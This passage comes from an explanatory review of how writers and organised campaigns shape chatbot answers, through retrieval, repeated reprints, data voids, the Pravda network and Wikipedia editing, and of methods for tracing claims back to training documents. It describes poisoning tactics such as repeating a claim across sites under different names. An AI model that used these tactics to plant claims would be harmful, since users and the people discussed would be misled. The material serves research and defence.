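Timing is another difference. Brazilek and Dunn, Wu and colleagues, and Churina and colleagues all added their texts to finished models, so the models were trained on those texts last. A critic's posts are normally scattered through pretraining, and the model is trained on a lot of other text afterward. The experiments therefore probably overstate the effect that the same number of posts would have in pretraining.

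Most of these experiments also made the model choose between two answers. If a chatbot instead says that opinions about Tellwick differ, the critic's 34% of the documents might affect which criticisms it mentions and how much space it gives them. A choice between "respected" and "discredited" would not measure those effects.

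## How models weigh sources they read while answering

When a chatbot searches the web, it relies on a handful of pages, so a writer can influence its answer by getting one page into that handful. A critic who wrote 25 of the 100,000 documents about a politician would have little influence through pretraining, but would have a lot if one of those documents were among the five pages the chatbot read.

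### From question to answer

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The software rewrites the user's question as search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. Another program scores these for relevance and credibility. The language model then writes an answer from the selected passages and cites some of them.

A chatbot can also answer without citing anything. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Grok included citations in every answer Liu and colleagues collected, but they asked different questions and probably used a different version of Grok.

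One writer's pages can come to dominate at any of these steps. "Why is Tellwick discredited?" produces different search queries from "Is Tellwick respected?" and tends to find pages that use the critic's favourite word. The chatbot then uses only some of the pages it finds. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in records of real use, chatbots cited between 1.7% and 34.0% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the product. The cited pages tended to come from domains ranked higher in Tranco, a list of popular websites. Tranco ranks whole sites, so a critic's comment on Reddit benefits from Reddit's popularity, an advantage that a careful report on Tellwick's own site lacks. In the last step, the model could attribute one commenter's complaint to "critics" in general.

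### How often chatbots cite Wikipedia and Reddit

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten Chinese and Western AI products and collected 17,211 citations. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia more than any other site, in 3.2% of its citations. Grok and Google's AI search cited Reddit most, and Reddit supplied about 3.3% of all citations in the study. The 20 most cited sites accounted for 20.5% to 70.8% of citations, depending on the product. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found that citations were concentrated, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68 across the sites cited in 2,848 answers about politics, health and the environment.

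Wikipedia's 3% share of citations comes from questions Liu and colleagues asked about products, software, news and general opinions, which thousands of pages cover. Its share is probably much higher for a small institute that has an article there and little coverage elsewhere. Counting citations also gives each one equal weight, although a model may take most of its answer from one page.

Language models can cite different kinds of sources even when they use the same search system. *Search Arena* (2025) compared two such models from the search company Perplexity. The one that reasoned before answering cited more blogs and community sites and fewer Wikipedia articles. Which product a critic influences more might therefore depend on whether they mainly write on forums or edit Wikipedia.

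Liu and colleagues also published test pages and checked whether chatbots cited them. The chatbots cited these pages far more often on an invented topic with no earlier coverage than on a widely discussed one. Some kept citing the pages for days after the researchers deleted them, so a retraction may take a while to reach users.

### Trusted sources and repeated text

Once the model has its pages, it may have to choose between them. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. Each pair described the same invented person, organisation, building or other subject and differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers asked for that detail, first without naming any sources and then with an invented source attached to each table. They measured the preference for source x over source y as

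preference = P(x's answer | sources named) − P(x's answer | no sources named)

averaged over all the pairs. The subtraction removes any tendency to choose an answer for other reasons.

The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both agencies and newspapers over both individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title helped a person only slightly. If the charity regulator and an anonymous account disagree about Tellwick's registration, these models would tend to favour the regulator's version.

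Repetition reversed the models' preference for government sources over social media. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's table with a conflicting claim from social media, which they presented in three ways. When two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, the models' preference shifted toward that claim by an average of 33.9 percentage points. When one account's table appeared twice, the shift was 30.0 points. When a single table named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still sided with the government. Repeating the text therefore had a much larger effect than adding a second account.

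Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers with and without repetition. Training minimised

loss = 0.2 · D(old, new without repetition) + 0.8 · D(old, new with repetition)

where "old" stands for the original model's answer probabilities without repetition, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's preferences between sources, and the second penalises any change that repetition causes.

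The remedy worked fairly well when combined with an instruction to consider the sources. In conflicts between a government claim and a repeated claim with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The researchers tested the remedy on only one model, using tidy tables that repeated each other exactly. They don't know whether it would work on ordinary web pages, where the same claim appears in different words.

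### Three reprints of one story

Newspapers often repeat one another. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports finding near-copies at other outlets for 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most of the copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' matches were missing from the sample.

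The researchers tested whether models treat such copies as independent confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, showed each claim to four models as one or more short news reports, and asked whether it was true. Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows how many they accepted with reports.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
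|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

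The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted far more lies after three reprints than after one report. Llama 3.2 accepted no more lies after three copies from a single outlet than after one report, so its increase depended on the number of outlets. For phi4, both repetition and the number of outlets increased acceptance. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted nearly every lie after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant, but it reached 100% with different wordings.

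The forced choice between true and false doesn't explain these results. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it gave that answer for 68% of the claims after one report and for 4% after three copies. More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten, it fell to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4.

The single-outlet result for Llama 3.2 seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who found that repetition from a single account was enough to sway a model of the same name and size. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two conflicting claims, while Metales and colleagues asked whether an undisputed claim was true. Someone who repeats a claim on one site may therefore gain more when others dispute it than when nobody else has discussed the subject.

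Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the lies when a note said that the copies were reprints of one wire story. It had accepted 64% of the claims after one report without a note, so counting the copies as a single source doesn't explain the result. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people. A plain table listing each report's original source had almost the same effect on this model, but neither the note nor the table affected phi4.

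Labels that show where a passage came from make less difference on ordinary questions. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews an experiment in which keeping such labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. A label probably helps most when it shows that several passages depend on each other, but search results seldom contain that information.

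### Removing the copies

Metales and colleagues also tried to solve the problem by changing what the model reads. Their software groups apparent copies of a report into a chain and shows the model only the earliest one.

Software that compares wording finds lightly edited reprints but missed every article that a language model had rewritten. The researchers therefore added a second test, which compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in two articles:

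novelty = items in the later article that are missing from the earlier one / all items in the later article

If the novelty is below 0.4, the software treats the later article as a copy. Suppose a blogger's post about Tellwick contains ten such items, and eight of them are in the critic's article. The post's novelty is 0.2, so the model would receive only the critic's article.

For a more realistic test, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles. Showing one report per chain cut the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 57% to 9% when the articles were reprints, and from 67% to 14% when a language model had reworded them. When the rewriting model had also added invented details, the share fell only to 34%. The result for reprints makes the method look better than it is, because the same software had been used to find those reprints. The method also reduced acceptance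 of true claims, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2, which had needed repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

The defence is weaker when there are many copies. If software catches 92% of copies and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A missed copy then reaches the model looking like a second source. In practice the misses clustered in a few chains, so the defence worked better than this calculation suggests.

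The defence barely helped against sources that coordinate without copying each other. When two outlets agreed on a lie and each wrote its own article, phi4 accepted 62% of the lies without the defence and 61% with it. The software also recognised only 17% of the articles that shared an agency story or press release with another article, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

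### One person on several sites

Suppose Tellwick's critic posts the same complaint on a blog, in a newsletter and on a forum, using a different name and different wording each time. A chatbot that fetches all three pages gets three versions of the complaint from three outlets. Phi4 and both Gemini models accepted at least 97% of the lies presented this way. The effective number of authors is 1, but nothing on the pages shows that the same person wrote all three complaints.

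The novelty test might link the critic's pages if they all describe the same incident with the same names and dates. But if each page describes a different incident, the pages look like coordinated sources, which the test can't detect. The test would probably also miss an article by a journalist who interviews the critic and adds a quotation from Tellwick's director.

All of this can happen without deceit. The retired auditor who knows Tellwick's accounts might publish a report, summarise it in a newsletter and answer questions about it on a forum, always under the same name. A program could group those pages by author, but a model that treats them as three independent confirmations would be too confident in the auditor's conclusions, even if they are right.

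It is unclear how well these results apply to real chatbots. The models in the experiment read one-sentence reports rather than web pages, and all four are older than the leading models of late 2026. Prior knowledge also helped them resist false claims. When three copies contradicted a well-known fact, phi4 and the Gemini models accepted the false claim only 16–31% of the time. Prior knowledge would give Tellwick little protection.

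### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat its claims. Some think the network has succeeded in flooding the web, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Others blame data voids, which are topics with little reliable material.

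The misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard argued in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that flooding the web with articles can influence chatbots. Its analysts asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the network, Pravda, using three questions for each claim. One question was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 34% repeated the claim, 48% refuted it and 18% did neither. The analysts counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it also urged caution. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles.

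In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got very different numbers. They asked four chatbots 13 yes-or-no questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the Pravda network. The answers that cited the network usually cast doubt on the claim or presented it as disputed, and only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

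Alyukov and colleagues took five of their questions from NewsGuard, and five others closely matched obscure stories from the Pravda network, such as one about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. All 34 answers that cited the network were to these ten questions. The other three questions were on well-covered subjects, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and no answer to them cited the network. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when they find little else.

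The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap between 34% and 5%, since two thirds of NewsGuard's questions were leading or malicious. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) measured the effect of wording in 300 answers from four chatbots about the war in Ukraine. The chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. Only two links in the study led to the Pravda network, so the chatbots mostly found Russian state material through other sites.

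Alyukov and colleagues' results are good evidence that scarcity matters, but they don't rule out flooding. Flooding should have the most effect where nobody else has written anything, so both explanations predict citations on obscure questions. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at data voids would choose obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network republishes almost everything. But such a network will still fill some voids by accident. According to an article in Lawfare, false stories also fill data voids once they have spread across enough fringe sites. A better test would keep the amount of other coverage fixed and vary the number of Pravda pages, which none of these studies did.

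Later studies suggest that chatbots seldom repeat Kremlin propaganda overall but often do so where reliable coverage is missing. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) report from a larger, automated test that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, even when asked about stories the Kremlin is promoting. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

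The language of a question can also leave an assistant with few reliable sources to retrieve. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The share did not rise before the vote, so the researchers attribute it mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

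For a small institute such as Tellwick, a data void is the normal condition, and a critic can fill it without millions of articles.

### What happens when the sources take sides

An experiment in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* varied the sources four models could read while answering 720 questions about which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The questions were in English and in the claimants' languages. The models answered with no retrieved text, with Wikipedia articles, or with articles from the claimants' state media.

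Retrieving Wikipedia articles brought the English answers closer to the answer key in seven of eight comparisons. Retrieving state media moved them further away in eight of 16 comparisons and closer in two. These results may make state media look worse than it is, because the answer key came from Wikipedia.

In one arrangement, a question in Russian retrieved only Russian state media, a question in Ukrainian only Ukrainian state media, and so on. The answers varied more between languages in this arrangement than when every question could draw on all the claimants' media. They varied most when the models read each country's English-language articles, which are aimed at foreigners.

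Pooling the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent, but also moved them furthest from Wikipedia's answers. The four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, are old, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot's answer about Tellwick would depend less on the wording of the question if its search found both the critic's pages and a reply to them.

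## Tracing a model's claim back to documents and authors

Suppose a chatbot, with web search switched off, says that Tellwick "withdrew its flagship report and never properly apologised". Tellwick's director suspects the claim came from the critic and wants evidence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of source. A corroborative source agrees with the claim, whether or not the model trained on it. A contributive source is a training document without which the model would have written something else. Anyone with a search engine can look for corroborative sources, but finding contributive ones requires the training data and usually the model as well.

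### Matching the text

The simplest method is to search the training data for the model's exact words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. For one model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples.

The program finds the longest stretches of the answer that fall within a single sentence and appear word for word in the data. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words such as "Tellwick". For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps up to 23 stretches. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges any overlaps, and ranks the documents by the distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The search takes only about 4.5 seconds because the developers have already sorted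 every position in the data by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words.

This method needs the complete training data but not the model's weights. Only OpenAI could run it on the data behind ChatGPT.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, or even that the document supports the output. The phrase "never properly apologised" in a claim about someone else might match a blog post about a footballer. Rewording can also prevent a match with a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match.

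### Comparing gradients

A second family of methods looks for documents that made the model more likely to give the answer, whatever their wording. When a model trains on a document, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which has one number for each weight showing how quickly the loss on that document would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm then moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the critic's post and the chatbot's answer have similar gradients, training on the post also makes the answer more probable.

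Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, turned this into an estimate of what would happen without a document:

I(z, a) = −∇L(a, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

Here z is a training document, a is the answer being investigated and θ is the set of trained weights. L(a, θ) is the model's loss on the answer, and ∇L(a, θ) is the gradient of that loss. The ᵀ turns that gradient from a column into a row, so multiplying it by the column to its right gives a single number. H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes with each weight. Its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for the rest of the training data, on which some changes to the weights raise the loss more than others.

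I(z, a) is the rate at which the loss on answer a changes as document z gets more weight in training. Each of the n documents normally has weight 1/n, so removing z changes the loss by about −I(z, a)/n. With 1,000 documents and I(z, a) = −500, removing z would raise the loss by about 0.5. If the answer is one token, its probability would fall by about 39%, since e⁻⁰·⁵ is about 0.61.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum. On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Language models violate both assumptions, and H would have 64 quintillion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied one to models with up to 52 billion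 parameters. It cautions that the results concern what the pretrained model could output, not why the finished assistant produced one response rather than another.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a cheaper method called TrackStar. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million web passages in its pretraining data. For each passage, TrackStar

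- computes the gradient and divides each entry by its typical size during training, so that a few erratic weights don't dominate;
- compresses the list to 65,536 numbers by random projection;
- reduces the components that mostly reflect the form of the question, such as "is located in the following country"; and
- rescales the list to length 1.

It treats the answer in the same way and computes

score(z, a) = G(z) · G(a)

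where G is the processed gradient. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives a score between −1 and 1. TrackStar needs the weights, the training data and the training algorithm's record of typical gradient sizes. The compressed gradients filled 87 terabytes, but the researchers could reuse them for every new question.

### Matching, influential and original documents

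Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with keyword search on 5,415 factual questions. Keyword search put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the questions, and TrackStar did so for 51.5%. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and those from keyword search raised it by 0.83. Adding a step at the end of training differs from leaving a passage out from the start, but retraining the model for every question would have taken far too much computation.

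Some influential passages didn't mention the subject. The model correctly gave Addis Ababa as the place where someone called Alemayehu Shumye died, but TrackStar's top passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu G. Mariam. The answer may have come partly from associations with the first name. Similarly, a model's description of Tellwick as "discredited" might come mainly from articles about other research charities. Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap between the passages that influence an answer and those that state it may be smaller in today's leading models.

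A claim may originate in a different document from the one that best matches the model's wording or the one that most influenced the model. Suppose the critic first accused Tellwick in a forum thread that the developer's filters discarded. A newspaper reworded the accusation, and a study site summarised the newspaper. The study site's wording might match the chatbot's answer, even though the newspaper had more influence on the model. A search of the training data could not find the thread where the accusation began, so the director would have to compare dates, follow links and perhaps ask the journalist.

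### Working backwards through training

A more accurate way to measure influence is to follow it through every step of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give each training document i an importance wᵢ, which is 1 if the document counts normally and 0 if it is absent. They write f(w) for some measurement of the finished model, such as the log probability of "discredited". Their prediction is

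f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂wᵢ) · (wᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the measurement with every document included, and ∂f/∂wᵢ is how quickly f changes as document i gains importance.

To find these rates, the program first calculates how f depends on each weight of the finished model. It then reloads the model as it was just before the last training step, along with the documents used in that step. It calculates how much each document affected f through that step, and how f depended on the weights beforehand. It repeats this for each earlier step, back to the start of training, and adds up each document's contributions.

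The tracing method that Ilyas and Engstrom tested requires the data, the order in which the model read it, the starting weights and the exact training procedure. For every question, it also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. They tested it by removing random parts of the data used to fine-tune a model with 2 billion parameters. When they removed 1%, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while older methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more. They traced only the fine-tuning, and pretraining a leading commercial model takes far more computation.

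A model's belief should hold across many wordings of a question, so the compute needed for each wording matters. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that one backward pass can measure any weighted combination of questions. A researcher who only needs the average over 50 wordings of "Is Tellwick respected?" could therefore run one pass instead of 50.

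### A test with invented wiki pages

Nobody knows the true source of a model's claim about a real subject, so it is hard to tell whether a tracing method has found it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided this problem by generating 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. They trained nine open models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and asked each model short questions about them. They then tested whether a tracing method could find the source of each answer.

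The researchers added "anti-documents" to defeat simple word matching. These kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts that answered the questions. The researchers also disguised the questions in four ways. The table shows the percentage of the time that a correct source appeared in a method's top ten results, averaged over the nine models.

| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
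|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

The text search column shows the best of eleven methods for each model and type of question. SteerFuse combines text search with a comparison between the answer and the model's internal activity as it reads each document. ScoringModel is a small network that the researchers trained on answers with known sources.

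Real cases are probably harder. Nobody has a list of known sources for a commercial model's pretraining, so there would be little data for training a method like ScoringModel. The correct article was always among the candidates, but the critic's thread might not be in the training data at all. The low scores for indirect questions are especially concerning for reputations, because a user may ask whether to donate to Tellwick without asking whether it is respected.

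Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". They offer their methods to help human reviewers, not to assign legal or causal responsibility automatically. The warning is justified, because neither method tests what the model would have said without the document. If the critic's post came first in such a ranking, Tellwick's lawyers would have a lead to investigate but no proof that the post caused the model's claim.

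### From documents to authors

A Wikipedia article can have many authors, so tracing a claim to the article doesn't identify who wrote the claim. But Wikipedia keeps every revision. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) used a program called WikiWho to trace every word in English Wikipedia's articles up to October 2016 to the edit that introduced it. WikiWho compares each revision with all earlier ones, first matching identical paragraphs, then identical sentences, and then comparing the remaining text word by word. If a vandal deletes a sentence and somebody restores it, the original author keeps the credit. In an earlier test, the program credited the right person for about 95% of words.

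*WPTokens* (Joubert, 2026) follows whole sentences across French Wikipedia up to April 2026. It counts a reworded sentence as the same one as long as about half the characters still match, and records who added, reworded, moved or deleted it. About 61% of the sentences were still present in April 2026, so a model trained on that month's dump would miss many authors' work.

Suppose the admirer wrote "Tellwick is a respected institute" and the critic changed "respected" to "discredited". WikiWho would credit the critic with one word in five, and Joubert's method would record a small update to the admirer's sentence. Neither would show that the critic had reversed the sentence's meaning. Both methods also lose track of text moved from another article, and they treat an editor who pastes in a quotation as its author. Forum comments are easier to attribute because each has a username, but the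 username doesn't show whether the same person also edits Wikipedia.

Once every text has an author, an author's influence can be defined as the change in a model's answer if all of that author's text were removed:

influence of author a = f(D) − f(D without Tₐ)

D is the training collection, Tₐ is everything in it that author a wrote, and f is the measurement after training on that collection. This definition of influence leaves out deletions. If a critic removes two paragraphs of praise and writes nothing, Tₐ is empty and the measured influence is zero. To include deletions, a researcher would have to restore the lost paragraphs and guess what other editors would have done with them.

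Measuring an author's influence directly means retraining the model without the author's writing, preferably several times, because random differences between training runs also change the answer. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of removing 50 passages, one at a time, from a collection of only 1,024. Predicting the effect of removing a group of documents with MAGIC takes much less computation, because it only requires adding up their estimated individual effects. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) applies TrackStar and MAGIC to real Wikipedia edits about animal welfare.

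Adding up the influence scores of an author's documents may be better for ranking authors than for measuring the size of each author's effect. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of data were well correlated, even when the predictions were far off in size.

### When ten pages make the same claim

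Repetition makes these sums especially misleading. Suppose the critic publishes a page calling Tellwick "discredited", nine other pages paraphrase the claim, and another page calls Tellwick "respected". If the model matches these proportions, it outputs "discredited" with probability 10/11, or 90.9%.

Removing only the critic's page leaves nine pages against one, so the probability falls to 90.0%. The critic's measured influence is 0.9 percentage points, and each of the nine copies gets the same score. But removing all ten pages reduces the probability to zero, a change of 90.9 points. The ten separate effects add up to only 9.1 points, a tenth of their joint effect. MAGIC's formula would underestimate the joint effect slightly more. With k pages making the claim, the probability is k/(k + 1), which rises at a rate of 1/(k + 1)² per page. For k = 10, that is 1/121 per page, or about 8.3 points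 for all ten.

Whether the critic is responsible for 0.9 points or 90.9 depends on how the other nine pages came about. If their authors copied the critic, none of those pages would exist without the original, and the larger figure is fair. If they read the withdrawn report and reached the same conclusion themselves, the smaller figure is closer. A model trained on the eleven pages would be the same in both cases, so no analysis of the model can show which figure is right.

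Repetition also makes the source documents harder to find. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, each stated in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. They measured the share of a fact's documents that an attribution method ranked at the top. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for one gradient method, TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for another, EK-FAC.

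Claims that a model has learned thoroughly may be hard to trace to documents, partly because of how training works. The gradient for a token shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. At 99% confidence, the gradient is a hundredth of the size it would be without that factor. Each document that makes a well-learned claim may therefore give only a weak signal, and averaging over the document's other words dilutes it further. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. They tested this only on one-token answers and still advise caution in real-world use.

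Larger models may make the problem worse. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning but different wording produce the same gradients. For such a model, the nine paraphrases would be much like exact copies.

### Why a chatbot's citations don't settle it

A chatbot's citations lead to pages it retrieved, not to the documents it trained on. Even a correctly cited page may have played no part in the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that has already learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then retrieves a page containing that fact and cites it. The answer looks the same as if the model had taken the fact from the page.

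*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model's claim comes from the pages it retrieved or from its training. The researcher changes a fact everywhere in the retrieved pages, including their titles, and has the model answer again. If the pages gave 2021 as the year Tellwick withdrew its report and now give 2017, a model that relies on them should answer 2017. If it still answers 2021, it is relying on its training. The researcher can't use the test when the question contains the fact, and has to discard answers that give both dates or neither. The test also requires control over what the model reads, which users of a finished chatbot seldom have, and it doesn't identify the training document the date came from.

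### Comparing models before and after an edit

Outsiders can't run TrackStar or MAGIC on a closed model. Their best option is to compare two versions of the model, one trained before a dated Wikipedia edit and one trained after it. They would ask both versions the same questions in many wordings, with web search off, and do the same for similar articles that nobody changed. The estimated effect is

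effect = (after − before, edited pages) − (after − before, unchanged pages)

For example, suppose editors removed a paragraph about a past failing from each of 40 articles on small charities, while 40 similar articles kept theirs. The older model mentions the failing in 60% of its answers about each group. The newer one mentions it in 30% of answers about the edited group and 50% about the unchanged group. The effect of the edits is (30 − 60) − (50 − 60), or −20 percentage points. Without the unchanged articles, a researcher would have attributed the whole 30-point drop to the edits.

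Several things could still mislead the researcher. The newer model may have trained on an old copy of Wikipedia, as Olmo 3 did, that doesn't include the edit. Mirrors and news stories may preserve the deleted paragraph, which would hide the edit's effect. The researcher is likely to overestimate that effect if an outside event, such as an inquiry clearing the charities, caused both the edit and a wave of other coverage. The newer model may also be larger or have different post-training, and comparison with the unchanged pages corrects for this only if it affects both groups equally. A larger model might retain more information about obscure charities, for example, so the two groups need to be about equally well known.

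Choosing the pages at random would remove some of these problems. *Externalities in Knowledge Production* (2019) describes a field experiment, unrelated to language models, on the pages of 60 cities in the French, German and Italian Wikipedias. In August 2014, the researchers added text to some pages and left the others as controls. The difference in length between the groups remained fairly stable until September 2018, so such additions can last long enough to reach a later model's training data. A similar experiment on reputations would affect real people and organisations, so researchers would have to add only accurate, well-sourced text.

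The number of edited pages also matters. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models if the starting weights or the order of the documents differ. Much of this random variation should average out across 40 edited pages. With a single page, such as Tellwick's, or a dated removal from Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, a change in the answer could easily be due to chance.

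## Studies of organised writing and its effect on models

Researchers have far more to measure when a group has edited a hundred Wikipedia pages than when a single article has changed. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians (PAW) are a loose coalition of volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to articles on fast-food chains, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. In June 2026, Brazilek and colleagues used PAW's own records of 125 edits to 115 pages to test whether the group's work affects language models.

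One of these edits covers a restaurant company's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint that progress was slow. The researchers say PAW's edits are factual and have survived Wikipedia's normal review. But the group deliberately emphasises animal welfare, so its edits change an article's framing even when every sentence is true. In a discussion of the study on the forum LessWrong, *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, one reply defended the edits as giving a more nuanced view of each subject.

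### Testing the animal welfare edits

Brazilek and colleagues looked for edited pages that had both a distinct animal welfare section and a section of similar length on something else, such as the company's history. They found 36 pairs, or 72 sections, on 31 pages. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as "What is Supermarket D's animal welfare policy?", and 90 about other matters, such as how many stores Supermarket D has. For each question, they used TrackStar, which compares gradients, to rank the 72 sections by their apparent influence on Llama 3.1 8B.

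PAW's sections filled 68% of the top five places for the animal welfare questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the other questions they filled 52%, which is no different from chance.

This test mainly shows that the model distinguishes the two topics, so the result is weaker than it looks. A section about hens should resemble a question about hens more than a section about store locations does, whoever wrote it. TrackStar can also score text that a model never trained on, and the paper doesn't establish that Llama 3.1 had trained on these edits.

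For a more direct test, the researchers trained a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 236 documents, half of them sections from PAW's edits and half random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They then used MAGIC to trace each document's influence back through training. Because the order of the documents affects the result, they repeated the test with five random orders. In all five, the ten most influential documents for the animal welfare questions were PAW's. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten were PAW's.

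MAGIC's estimates seem accurate here. In each run, the researchers checked its predictions for five subsets of the documents. Random guessing would rank five subsets correctly once in 120 tries, so one success would mean little, but MAGIC ranked them correctly in all ten runs across the two sets of questions.

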